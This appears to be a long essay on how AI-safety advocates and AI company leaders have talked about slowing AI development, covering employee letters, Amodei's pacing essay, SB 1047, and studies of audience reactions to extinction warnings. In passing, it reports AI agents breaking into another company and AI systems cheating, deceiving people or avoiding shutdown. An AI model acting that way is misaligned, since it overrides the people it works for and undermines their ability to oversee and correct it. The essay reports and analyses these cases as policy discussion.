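The signers were the people safety advocates had been afraid of offending. One count, which estimated staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. About 96% of the staff at those companies hadn't, and some of them may dislike the idea. Signing also took less courage at a company whose management had endorsed the letter. But Byrnes's prediction that AI researchers would regard people who wanted to slow AI as enemies was wrong about many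 senior researchers.

The signers asked for the means to slow AI down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the letter had won so many signatures partly because of this choice, and partly because it avoided the words "pause" and "slowdown" and did not spell out the threat to human existence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately reported the request as one for tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". At CNN, Gold wrote that staff had "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI. She quoted the actual request in her next paragraph, but anyone who read only the opening would have thought the employees had demanded more than they did.

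Nate Soares of MIRI had the opposite complaint, that the statement was too soft. It opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares objected that experts were arguing over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%, and that anyone would close a bridge with odds like those. He thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean a few hacking incidents, when some signers meant the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many important people to sign. Critics have made a more serious accusation, that some safety advocates hid their support for a complete halt.

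### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei went further on 12 September. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were early signs of AI systems improving themselves and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. He wasn't asking for a complete halt. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sets out the three steps he proposed. Outside evaluators would get the same access to AI systems as employees, leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would extend the coordination to authoritarian countries.

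Rival company heads answered within days:

| Who replied | What he accepted | What he left open or added |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Pacing, and outside evaluators at OpenAI | Companies needn't wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Everything else |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay's general direction | The details, which he linked to his company's proposal for an industry standards body |
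| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Independent auditors and work on ways to coordinate | A handful of companies must not control AI |

Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* quotes Musk, Altman and Hassabis, and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* adds Nadella. Of the four, only Altman made a definite promise, and it covered the easiest of the three steps. Nobody had yet agreed to limit what they would build.

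Others distrusted Amodei himself. The investor David Sacks questioned his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. An outsider can reasonably want a slowdown without wanting the leading company to design it. In 2022 Alexander had imagined rules that would let three big companies build AGI slowly and keep everybody else out, an idea he disliked but was willing to accept.

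By 14 September, President Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord resembles Amodei's first step, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

In 2022 Grace was trying to get people to consider slowing AI down at all. People who want some restraint now argue about what kind. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a post on Less Wrong, notes that calls for a pause have grown since the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, but favors slower progress that gives scientists time to understand existing systems.

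### Whether the silence cost anything

One explanation of this history is that safety advocates wasted years by not discussing a workable idea. Another is that nobody with power would have listened until AI systems became alarming.

The timing favours the second explanation. The 2023 letter came about a week after GPT-4, and the July 2026 statement came within days of OpenAI disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei says the earlier call for a pause was different because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He may be right, but this account also conveniently excuses the companies that didn't pause in 2023.

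AI researchers, however, were already worried before ChatGPT. In the survey Grace cited, from the summer of 2022, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5–10%, which suggests they wouldn't have laughed at the subject. They could have believed in the risk without supporting a slowdown, but safety advocates could have asked them. Three months after Grace described a quasi-taboo, Bengio, Russell and thousands of others signed a pause letter. How quickly they signed suggests that the taboo was much stronger among safety advocates than among the people they were afraid of alienating.

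The advocates had one good reason for caution: they worried that public attention would set off a race. Transformer reports that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But OpenAI's founders were presumably attracted by the prospect of powerful AI, which Bostrom had already made public. A proposal to slow AI down probably wouldn't have attracted many more people.

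In 2023 people could talk openly about slowing AI down, but doing it wasn't workable. Part of the reason is that, as the signers of the July statement say, the world lacks the tools to pace AI development. Governments would need ways to check that a rival had really slowed down, and those could take years to develop. People could have started on them in 2016 without convincing anyone that the AI of 2016 was dangerous. Some were working on coordination in private, but the plans in the governance papers that Dai read in 2019 were for a milder kind of coordination. If silence did any harm, it was probably by holding back this preparation.

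One defender of the field's past strategy argues that an earlier slowdown would have gained nothing, because public alarm depends on how capable AI is. If dangerous AI came two years later, the alarm would too. That may be true of alarm, but diplomats and engineers can use the extra two years even without it.

Researchers could help to separate the explanations by checking when and where support for slowing AI rose. If it rose after new systems and accidents even where nobody had campaigned, the technology was the main cause. The others could have started campaigning sooner if support rose where people had campaigned before any such event. Researchers could also ask the July signers when they would first have signed such a statement and what changed their minds, though emails and staff surveys from the time would be more reliable than their memories.

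Records of private conversations with officials and company heads before 2023 would be the most useful. If those people heard the idea of slowing AI down and dismissed it as absurd, AI probably had to improve before they would take the idea seriously. The records can't show how they would have responded if nobody raised it with them.

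## Concealing one's views from policymakers, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 some people were already raising the idea of a halt with politicians. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, had discussed pauses with politicians, investors, business contacts and members of the AI safety community. In "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" (2023), they complained that too many of these people wanted progress towards AGI to stop but said something milder in public. The reasoning they had heard went roughly as follows:

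- A halt would be good, but it is infeasible.
- It is better to ask for something feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
- A halt lies outside the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in politics without seeming extreme. Anyone who asks for one will lose credibility on the feasible proposals.
- People should therefore be tactical about what they say, while avoiding outright falsehoods.

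When MIRI made its research private in 2018, it announced the policy, so outsiders knew it was withholding work. A politician who hears only the feasible proposal gets no such warning and may assume the proposal is the speaker's whole opinion.

### The charge of lying

Leahy and Alfour argued on moral grounds that hiding beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. They called it "lying for personal gain" when people do this to gain influence, even if they mean to use the influence well. They wanted a strong rule against lying in public about grave matters, and thought a promise to do good later was far too weak a reason to break it.

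Leahy and Alfour also thought the tactic was failing. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to stop making them more powerful if its safeguards fall behind. Many people in AI safety endorsed these policies much more loudly than they called for the halt they privately wanted. One safety organisation described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. People then repeatedly told Leahy and Alfour that they were in a minority, and that most of the safety community saw an acceptable way to continue developing AI.

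Their most interesting practical argument is that people who keep quiet about a view make it costlier for others to voice it. A small calculation shows how this could trap a whole field. Suppose that stating the view brings a person a benefit of 3 and costs 10(1 − s), where s is the share of the field already stating it. (The numbers are invented.) Speaking is then worthwhile if

3 > 10(1 − s)

which means that s must be above 70%. If nobody speaks, nobody has a reason to start, even if everyone privately agrees. A joint announcement could break the deadlock, and Leahy and Alfour imagined one, with a leading safety organisation and the field's largest funder declaring together that progress should stop.

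Under this calculation, Leahy and Alfour also needed to establish how many people in the field privately want a halt. If only half do, s can't rise above 50%, and speaking out remains risky however honest people become. They wrote that "many" people agreed with them in private but gave no count. An anonymous survey could have supplied one without putting anyone's reputation at risk.

### Omission and second-best policies

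In the comments, a critic whom other readers called Daniel objected to the word "lie". He accepted that hiding a belief can mislead people and may be dishonest, but said most people would call it a lie of omission at most. He thought the essay used a loaded word to put its opponents on the defensive. Another reader complained that this comment was by far the most popular even though it barely addressed whether safety advocates should speak out.

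Alfour later defined lying as communicating anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. He accepted that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is. Readers found the definition hard to apply. One asked who was supposed to do the predicting. Another asked how to answer a question honestly when the answer would reveal things their work contracts forbade them to disclose. Vaniver had raised a similar difficulty in 2019 about people who can state only some of their reasons.

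Daniel's other objection was that backing a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone may want a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. He thought this was fine unless the campaigner misrepresented the preference for $20 elsewhere. Similarly, a person could believe that a perfect society would pause AI and still think responsible scaling policies were the best policy to ask for.

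This seems right, but the exception covers much of what Leahy and Alfour were complaining about. They reported that most people "just fumble" when challenged to state their real view. In the wage example, legislators also know that wages are a matter of bargaining and that somebody asking for $15 may want more. A legislator who has only just heard of AI risk doesn't know that some experts want a complete halt, and can easily conclude that they are content with less. A speaker can avoid this by stating the preferred policy in one sentence before arguing for the feasible one.

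### MIRI's turn to blunt statements

Leahy and Alfour named Yudkowsky and Soares as the clearest public advocates of stopping. MIRI had given up outreach by 2018, but Soares began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023. Their reactions helped persuade him that the world was ready for a book. He and Yudkowsky started work on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in early 2024 and published it in September 2025.

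MIRI was now blunt about the danger of AI and the policy it wanted, but its staff still watched for details that could help developers. Rob Bensinger, who had worked there for 13 years, wrote in 2026 that avoiding anything that might speed up AI was still one of the most annoying constraints on his writing.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urged others to follow. He used "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem, in plain language. A speaker could do this politely, for instance by telling a senator that they could work together where their interests overlapped, even if they disagreed. A speaker also didn't have to share Soares's near-certainty of disaster. In his examples, a warning about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons is cowardly only if the speaker is mainly worried about superintelligence.

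Soares described a dinner in late 2024 with an elected official, where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might begin to wipe people out in as little as three years. The story shows that guests can underestimate an official, though an official who accepts such an invitation is presumably more interested in AI than most. People had also told Soares that politicians were probably saying what they thought their supporters wanted to hear, and he was not free to share enough detail to answer them.

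He could share the reactions to his book, which he and Yudkowsky had sent to possible endorsers before publication.

| Whom they approached | What happened |
|---|---|
| Famous people, by unsolicited email | Few replied |
| A group of media personalities | They said they didn't really endorse books, but many offered an appearance on their shows |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
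| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book privately |
| Seven national security professionals | Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time |
| People reached through a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Almost all took the subject seriously, and most gave a solid endorsement |

The most striking result is that five of the seven national security professionals praised the book. Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask, so the seven weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, the share of national security professionals who would praise the book could still lie anywhere from about 29% to 96% (95% confidence interval). The last row is less certain, because their table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos" and Soares thought he had probably forgotten a few failures.

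A Less Wrong moderator who promoted the essay found its argument only moderately convincing, suspecting that much of the effort had gone into getting strong quotations rather than representative ones. Another commenter, who wrote of the endorsements "we got", said they would have been surprising even if "maximally cherry-picked", because one usually can't find any that good. The endorsements are fair evidence that some respected outsiders take the claim seriously. They are weaker evidence about the typical official, and most elected officials refused to comment. None of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. Soares took their private praise as a sign that they were ready to listen, but their public silence suggests that the subject still seemed risky to them.

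It is also impossible to tell whether the endorsers praised the book because it was blunt or would have praised any competent book on AI risk, because nobody sent a milder one to a similar group.

### SB 1047 as a test of framing

Soares's main example of timidity was SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take steps against catastrophic harm. Soares summarized the bill as more or less requiring them to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

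Soares had advised the drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause human extinction, and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. A friend who helped write the bill thought the veto proved this advice "dead wrong", because the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if the legislature had weakened it a little more.

Soares, by contrast, concluded from politicians' objections that they thought they were looking at ordinary industrial regulation, because nobody had told them plainly that the concern was extinction. Senator Ted Cruz had said that regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance had said that it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares also thought the mild wording looked "fishy", since people who believed everyone was about to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for an annual report.

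The remarks Soares quoted from Cruz and Vance are weak evidence, since they were about regulation in general and neither man had a vote in California. Soares himself conceded that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate" between his view and his friend's, because each had found support for what they already believed. A veto is about as likely if the bill was too timid as if it was too bold. Vance later said that America might not be able to pause if China didn't. Some of Soares's friends took this to mean that Vance was set on a suicidal race, while Soares thought Vance was at last discussing the real problem.

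In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander gives a third explanation for the veto. Relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, he blames technology investors with political influence. He reports that one of them, Ron Conway, apparently lobbied against the bill and had earlier helped rally the industry behind Newsom when Californians tried to remove him from office. Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. It passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, but overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly vote was five short. The dispute about framing is therefore largely about what would have persuaded Newsom to sign the bill.

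In his letter, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That reason fits neither Soares's view nor his friend's. Alexander didn't believe Newsom, pointing out that opponents had feared the bill would burden small developers and that supporters had gladly promised it wouldn't.

The record gives some evidence on whether milder bills win support. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* gives an earlier Senate vote of 32–1, so the number of senators against the bill rose from one to nine while the legislature was weakening it. Lobbying was increasing at the same time, which may have hidden any benefit of the changes. Some opponents weren't satisfied. *SB 1047 is Amended*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, still calls the bill "a radical step", and *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI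 Bill* welcomes some of the amendments but quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren's complaint that there was "little evidentiary basis" for the bill. But Anthropic, which had hesitated over an earlier version, supported the bill after the legislature took its suggestions into account.

The best evidence for the drafter's view is that Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This evidence isn't decisive, because AI had improved in the meantime and experts Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency.

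It also isn't clear how much SB 1047's backers concealed. One of the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so anyone who looked up the sponsor could find the motive. Soares's complaint was about the text of the bill, which would also have reached legislators who didn't look up the sponsors.

### Replies to Soares

Most of the criticism in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. He agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their concerns. But Soares had originally advised sharing them as if they were obvious, and Shlegeris thought this was a mistake when the audience doesn't find them obvious, because listeners will wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and won't feel free to ask for the reasons.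 He preferred to state his worries plainly and signal which ones he expected people to accept easily, such as "AI is a huge deal", and which they would find harder, such as the idea that an AI might want to take our possessions. He admitted that he had got this wrong himself in a talk, for which a blogger had criticised him.

This applies Yudkowsky's old advice about inferential distance to politicians, and Soares mostly accepted it. He said he had meant that specialists get absorbed in arguing about whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90%. When an official asks how bad things look, he said, the specialists say they are unsure of the number and forget to mention that they consider the whole race reckless. Shlegeris doubted that this happened often.

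Another commenter gave a reason for hesitating other than cowardice. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may think a badly designed halt would make things worse, and so can't honestly just say "stop". The commenter compared doing so to the way Iranian leftists confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime, when a great deal depended on what replaced it. Someone replied that many such people do wish AI development would stop, but tell outsiders only that stopping is naive. The first commenter admitted having made this mistake and was now trying to mention the wish too. Mentioning it is close to the extra sentence that would answer Leahy and Alfour, and it doesn't require anyone to campaign for a halt.

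Shlegeris thought a more restrictive version of SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. This question is hard for Soares to answer because of who supported the bill. According to Ball, its supporters recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union, some of whom backed it even though they dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. They might not have supported a bill built around the risk of extinction.

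Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, one aimed openly at a danger that scientists and industry leaders had described, and not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He had no strong opinion on whether it would have been likelier to pass. As far as he could remember, he had told the drafters that his approach would lower the chance of passing but improve the public conversation, and would matter more if it did pass. The value of proposing a bill is then roughly

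V = pv + c

where p is the chance that it becomes law, v what the law would achieve, and c the effect of the debate on later policy. Suppose a mild bill has p = 40%, v = 1 and c = 0, which gives 0.4. If a blunt bill has p = 10%, v = 3 and c = 0.2, it comes to 0.5 and is the better choice, although it is only a quarter as likely to pass. If the debate has no effect, the blunt bill falls to 0.3 and the mild one wins. (All these figures are invented.) So Shlegeris could be right about the votes and Soares about the strategy.

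They also disagreed about the value of SB 1047. Soares thought the bill had at best not helped the debate and at worst done real harm, by giving the impression that annual reports could nearly solve the problem. A reader of Aaronson's post had argued for starting small, saying that first laws are usually bad and that legislators need something to improve on. Shlegeris thought the bill itself would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

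Soares also suggested that, since Newsom had vetoed the actual bill, a different one might in hindsight have had a better chance. But that is true of any alternative that could have passed, including a milder one, so it isn't an argument for bluntness.

The most important disagreement for later campaigns was about why opinion in Washington had changed. Shlegeris credited better AI "almost entirely". Soares agreed that better AI had some effect, and had noticed a marked change after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025. But staff had been receptive in 2023, and the dinner took place before DeepSeek's release. He thought that reports of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown had changed opinion at least as much as new abilities had, and that people who spoke bluntly had spent two years bringing such evidence to Congress. These causes are hard to separate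 because a lobbyist can't present an experiment until someone has built a system that misbehaves in it.

The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 and rejected Soares's advice did change their mind a little. They said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. But they still weren't sure that the bill should have been bolder, because words that succeeded in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Another commenter, who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023, remembered strong resistance behind the scenes to printing "extinction" or even "AGI". They thought that honesty and effectiveness had conflicted then but no longer did.

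### How AI companies describe the risk

Similar complaints about AI companies go back at least to the fight over SB 1047. *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, a comment on Less Wrong, criticises Anthropic for repeatedly warning against overregulation and for joining a trade group that opposed the bill. Its author wanted a responsible company to widen the range of acceptable policy and to tell the public about the dangers of superintelligence.

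Bensinger discussed this in 2026, evidently before Amodei publicly called for slower progress that September. He granted that Amodei had said alarming things, including that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But Amodei gave that figure when an interviewer asked him on stage, and Bensinger thought nobody outside the field would know what it meant. He wanted people to judge a company by its average statement, weighted by prominence. An outsider is much more likely to see a product launch than one paragraph of a long essay, so a company can truthfully say it has disclosed the danger even when most of its audience has never heard of it.

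In his most serious example, Amodei told lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to approach through policy, and suggested starting with nearer dangers as practice. Amodei expected very powerful AI within years, so "distant" misdescribed his own view. His suggestion could be defended as advice about where to begin, as Daniel had defended second-best policies, but by Daniel's standard the compromise was dishonest because Amodei also misstated what he believed about the larger danger.

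Bensinger quoted a related criticism of Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt thought the essay strongly implied that Anthropic had the technical problem covered. He did not believe this, and he expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff did not either. He also thought people skimming the essay might miss that Amodei saw a substantial possibility that most humans would be killed. He wished Amodei had separated what a reasonable government should do from what was achievable with limited political will.

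Someone whom Bensinger addresses as Scott replied that Anthropic's leaders simply disagreed with MIRI about how hopeless the situation was. Bensinger answered that he wasn't asking them to call it hopeless, and that a company could believe it had a chance of making superintelligence safe and still warn the public loudly that it might fail.

Bensinger was less certain about people outside the companies. After Shlegeris objected, he apologised for seeming to accuse Open Philanthropy's staff in general of playing down the risk, and accepted that many of them had very reasonable views. He had also concluded from the philosopher Will MacAskill's short review of Soares's book that MacAskill was fairly content with how things were going. Shlegeris pointed out that the review called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". Shlegeris thought that MacAskill put the chance at perhaps 5%, considered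 that far too high a risk, and regarded the companies as reckless. Bensinger thanked him and said this was helpful to know.

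## Tests of plain and softened messages on outsiders

Since 2022 a few people have recorded how outsiders react to warnings about AI risk. Their results bear on three claims from the earlier disputes: that outsiders will think the speaker is crazy, that framing should change with the audience, and that alarming claims backfire. Hardly any of these studies compare a blunt message with a milder version of it, so none settles the argument between Soares and his friend who helped draft SB 1047.

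### Briefing lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In late 2024 it began asking parliamentarians for meetings, where its staff described the risk of extinction and then asked them to support a short statement. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports on the first 70 or so people she briefed for the group, up to mid-May 2025. Just over a third were in the House of Commons, a similar share were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three of those she briefed publicly supported the campaign.

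Few of them knew much about the subject. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally asking a chatbot for help with tasks such as writing a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good. They were the kind of audience that worried Muehlhauser in 2011, when he feared that people without the background would penalise him for sounding crazy.

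The staffers and MPs who saw ControlAI's statement early all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but they were wrong. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 126 introductory briefings for parliamentarians and 14 for staff alone by February 2026, and more than 100 supporters. ControlAI (2026) put the success rate at about one in two. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the latest count of 125 signers and more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026, with a success rate of 48.5% among politicians who had not already supported the campaign.

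The number of signers is fairly easy to check, because supporting the campaign means taking a public position, but the number who listened and declined comes only from ControlAI. lgonza and the co-author disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft.

Briefings can't explain all 125 signatures. If 48.5% of the 160 meetings led to a signature, they produced about 78, so roughly 47 people must have signed without a briefing or before theirs began. Emails from constituents account for five to ten signatures, by lgonza's estimate. Many of the others were probably following colleagues. García Martínez found the first few supporters the hardest to win, but once there were 40 or 50, they introduced her to other lawmakers and the campaign spread faster. Leahy and Alfour argued that each person who keeps quiet makes it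 harder for others to speak, and here each signature seems to have made the next one easier. That also makes a late signature weaker evidence that the argument persuaded anyone.

The overall success rate rose from a third to nearly a half, so about 60% of the meetings after May 2025 must have succeeded, unless some early listeners signed late. Later listeners may have been influenced by colleagues who had already signed or by a year of alarming news about AI, or the presenters may have improved with practice.

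The people who agreed to a 45-minute meeting also selected themselves. García Martínez first approached lawmakers with an interest in AI, then wrote to everyone else. Of the 125 signers, 93 sat at Westminster, where they made up fewer than one in ten members. Politicians could ignore the email because they found the idea absurd or because they were busy. She warns that even in meetings, parliamentarians are too polite to say they think something is stupid, so she relies on signatures. Those who didn't sign may have disliked regulation or thought she was a crank.

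The briefings therefore refute only a strong version of the fear, that a campaigner who says "extinction" to politicians will lose the support of nearly all of them. They can't show how many politicians thought less of the speaker without saying so. Nobody tried a milder message on a similar group for comparison, which is also true of the endorsements Soares collected for his book.

García Martínez also prefers to open by showing lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk and letting them read the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it; some notice Bill Gates. She thinks opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" puts the burden of proof on an unknown campaigner. She is drawing on experience and didn't compare the two openings systematically. If she is right, though, the Singularity Institute could not have got the same results in 2011, when it had no such list to show.

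ControlAI's own statement is also less blunt than the word "extinction" suggests. It first reports that other people have called preventing extinction a priority. It then praises specialised AI, says superintelligence would threaten national security, and asks the government to keep a promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A lawmaker can sign all of this without personally predicting extinction or supporting a ban. ControlAI moved on to arguing for a ban as lawmakers came to understand the problem. So it tested a frightening warning with a moderate request, which is rather different from the public demand for a halt that Leahy and Alfour wanted from their colleagues.

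lgonza and the co-author call the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics, after comparing it with eight others. That depends on what one counts. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signers were MPs, which works out at roughly 35 a year. But 61% of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began, whereas only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI started.

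### Fitting the message to the audience

García Martínez had expected Conservative and Labour politicians to need different approaches, but a lawmaker's party made little difference. A background in computer science mattered more, as did an interest in other problems that require coordination, such as environmental ones. She advises campaigners never to change their message to please a listener, because the inconsistency will become obvious, but she does choose her explanations and examples to suit each listener.

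*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a pilot study of about 28 machine-learning researchers, randomly selected from the authors at three leading conferences. They spent about three and a half hours reading or watching eight introductions to AI safety, and rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

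The researchers most liked "More is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Gates about interviews with AI researchers and an essay by Sam Bowman came next. An essay by Cotra and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, both popular with effective altruists, came last. The researchers complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence and the views of other AI researchers.

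Researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it. Several readers of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* on Less Wrong pointed out that nobody had asked the researchers whether a text changed their minds. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, and one reader observed that an article on an unrelated topic could have won.

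The gap at the top was also small. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4. A commenter calculated that a gap at least this large would arise 29% of the time if researchers liked the two equally. The commenter treated the scores as coming from two separate groups, but the same people gave both, so comparing each person's two scores would have been a better test. Everyone also received the texts in the same order and could see who had written them. Another commenter wanted to swap the authors' names, suspecting that researchers call an argument "speculative" when it comes from somebody they don't respect. Gates agreed that status probably mattered.

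According to one commenter, Gates's talk deals with alignment and existential risk throughout. Researchers still liked it nearly as much as posts that avoid the subject. They knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have raised the talk's score, though Gates thought they had been willing to criticise. If the score reflects their real opinion, a speaker can appeal to these researchers by using evidence they respect, without leaving out existential risk.

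The commenters also argued about whether to start with ideas that researchers already accept. One thought that researchers might then work out some of the implications themselves and be readier for the arguments about extinction a year later. Another found this alarming because the same technique works just as well for a false conclusion. The first replied that nobody should say anything untrue, and that sceptics would be welcome to use the technique too. Starting with accepted ideas is close to Yudkowsky's advice about inferential distance, and it seems honest as long as the speaker doesn't hide where the argument is going.

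Gates and Burns ran their study in 2022, and researchers have seen a lot since then. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 emailed. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate such risks. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are.

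The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests explaining the concepts first. That may be good advice, but the correlation doesn't establish it, because concern may lead people to learn the concepts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in an AI safety fellowship, and people who join one are presumably already concerned. A little evidence suggests that conversation can have a lasting effect. Gates had interviewed AI researchers about these arguments, and *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% said five or six months later that the interview had affected their beliefs. However, some may have become less worried, and there was no comparison group.

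A proper test of framing randomly assigns people to read different texts. Field did this with four readings, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. But with about 28 people per text, such a test can reliably detect only differences of nearly a full point or more on a five-point scale.

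*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) separates wording from content more cleanly. Participants answer questions before and after reading a packet. Four packets describe an AI system in either human or plain terms. A fifth, called "Doomsday", contains articles about severe risks from AI and is used to check whether one reading session can shift opinions at all. But no packet gives the same warnings in milder words, so the experiment can't show whether softening them would help.

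### Whether alarming claims backfire

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing social biases. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors raised this objection to the 2023 pause letter. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the objection on 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none.

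The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. The increase was modest, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the increase of 0.31 was no longer significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

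The best evidence that existential headlines distract from immediate harms came from the second experiment, in which they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten. After correction, this effect just missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could well be chance.

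Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop worrying about present harms. But critics also worry about how governments and journalists spend their time and money. Readers' ratings don't measure this, because a reader can rate both problems as serious, while a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. Judging the effect on institutions would require comparing hearings, budgets and news stories from before and after the warnings became common.

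The headlines also had no advocate for readers to dislike, since Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. A live talk is a better test of how people react to an advocate. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book, talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

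That makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose by six percentage points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The change depended on how much they said they had already known about the arguments:

| Prior knowledge | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
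| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

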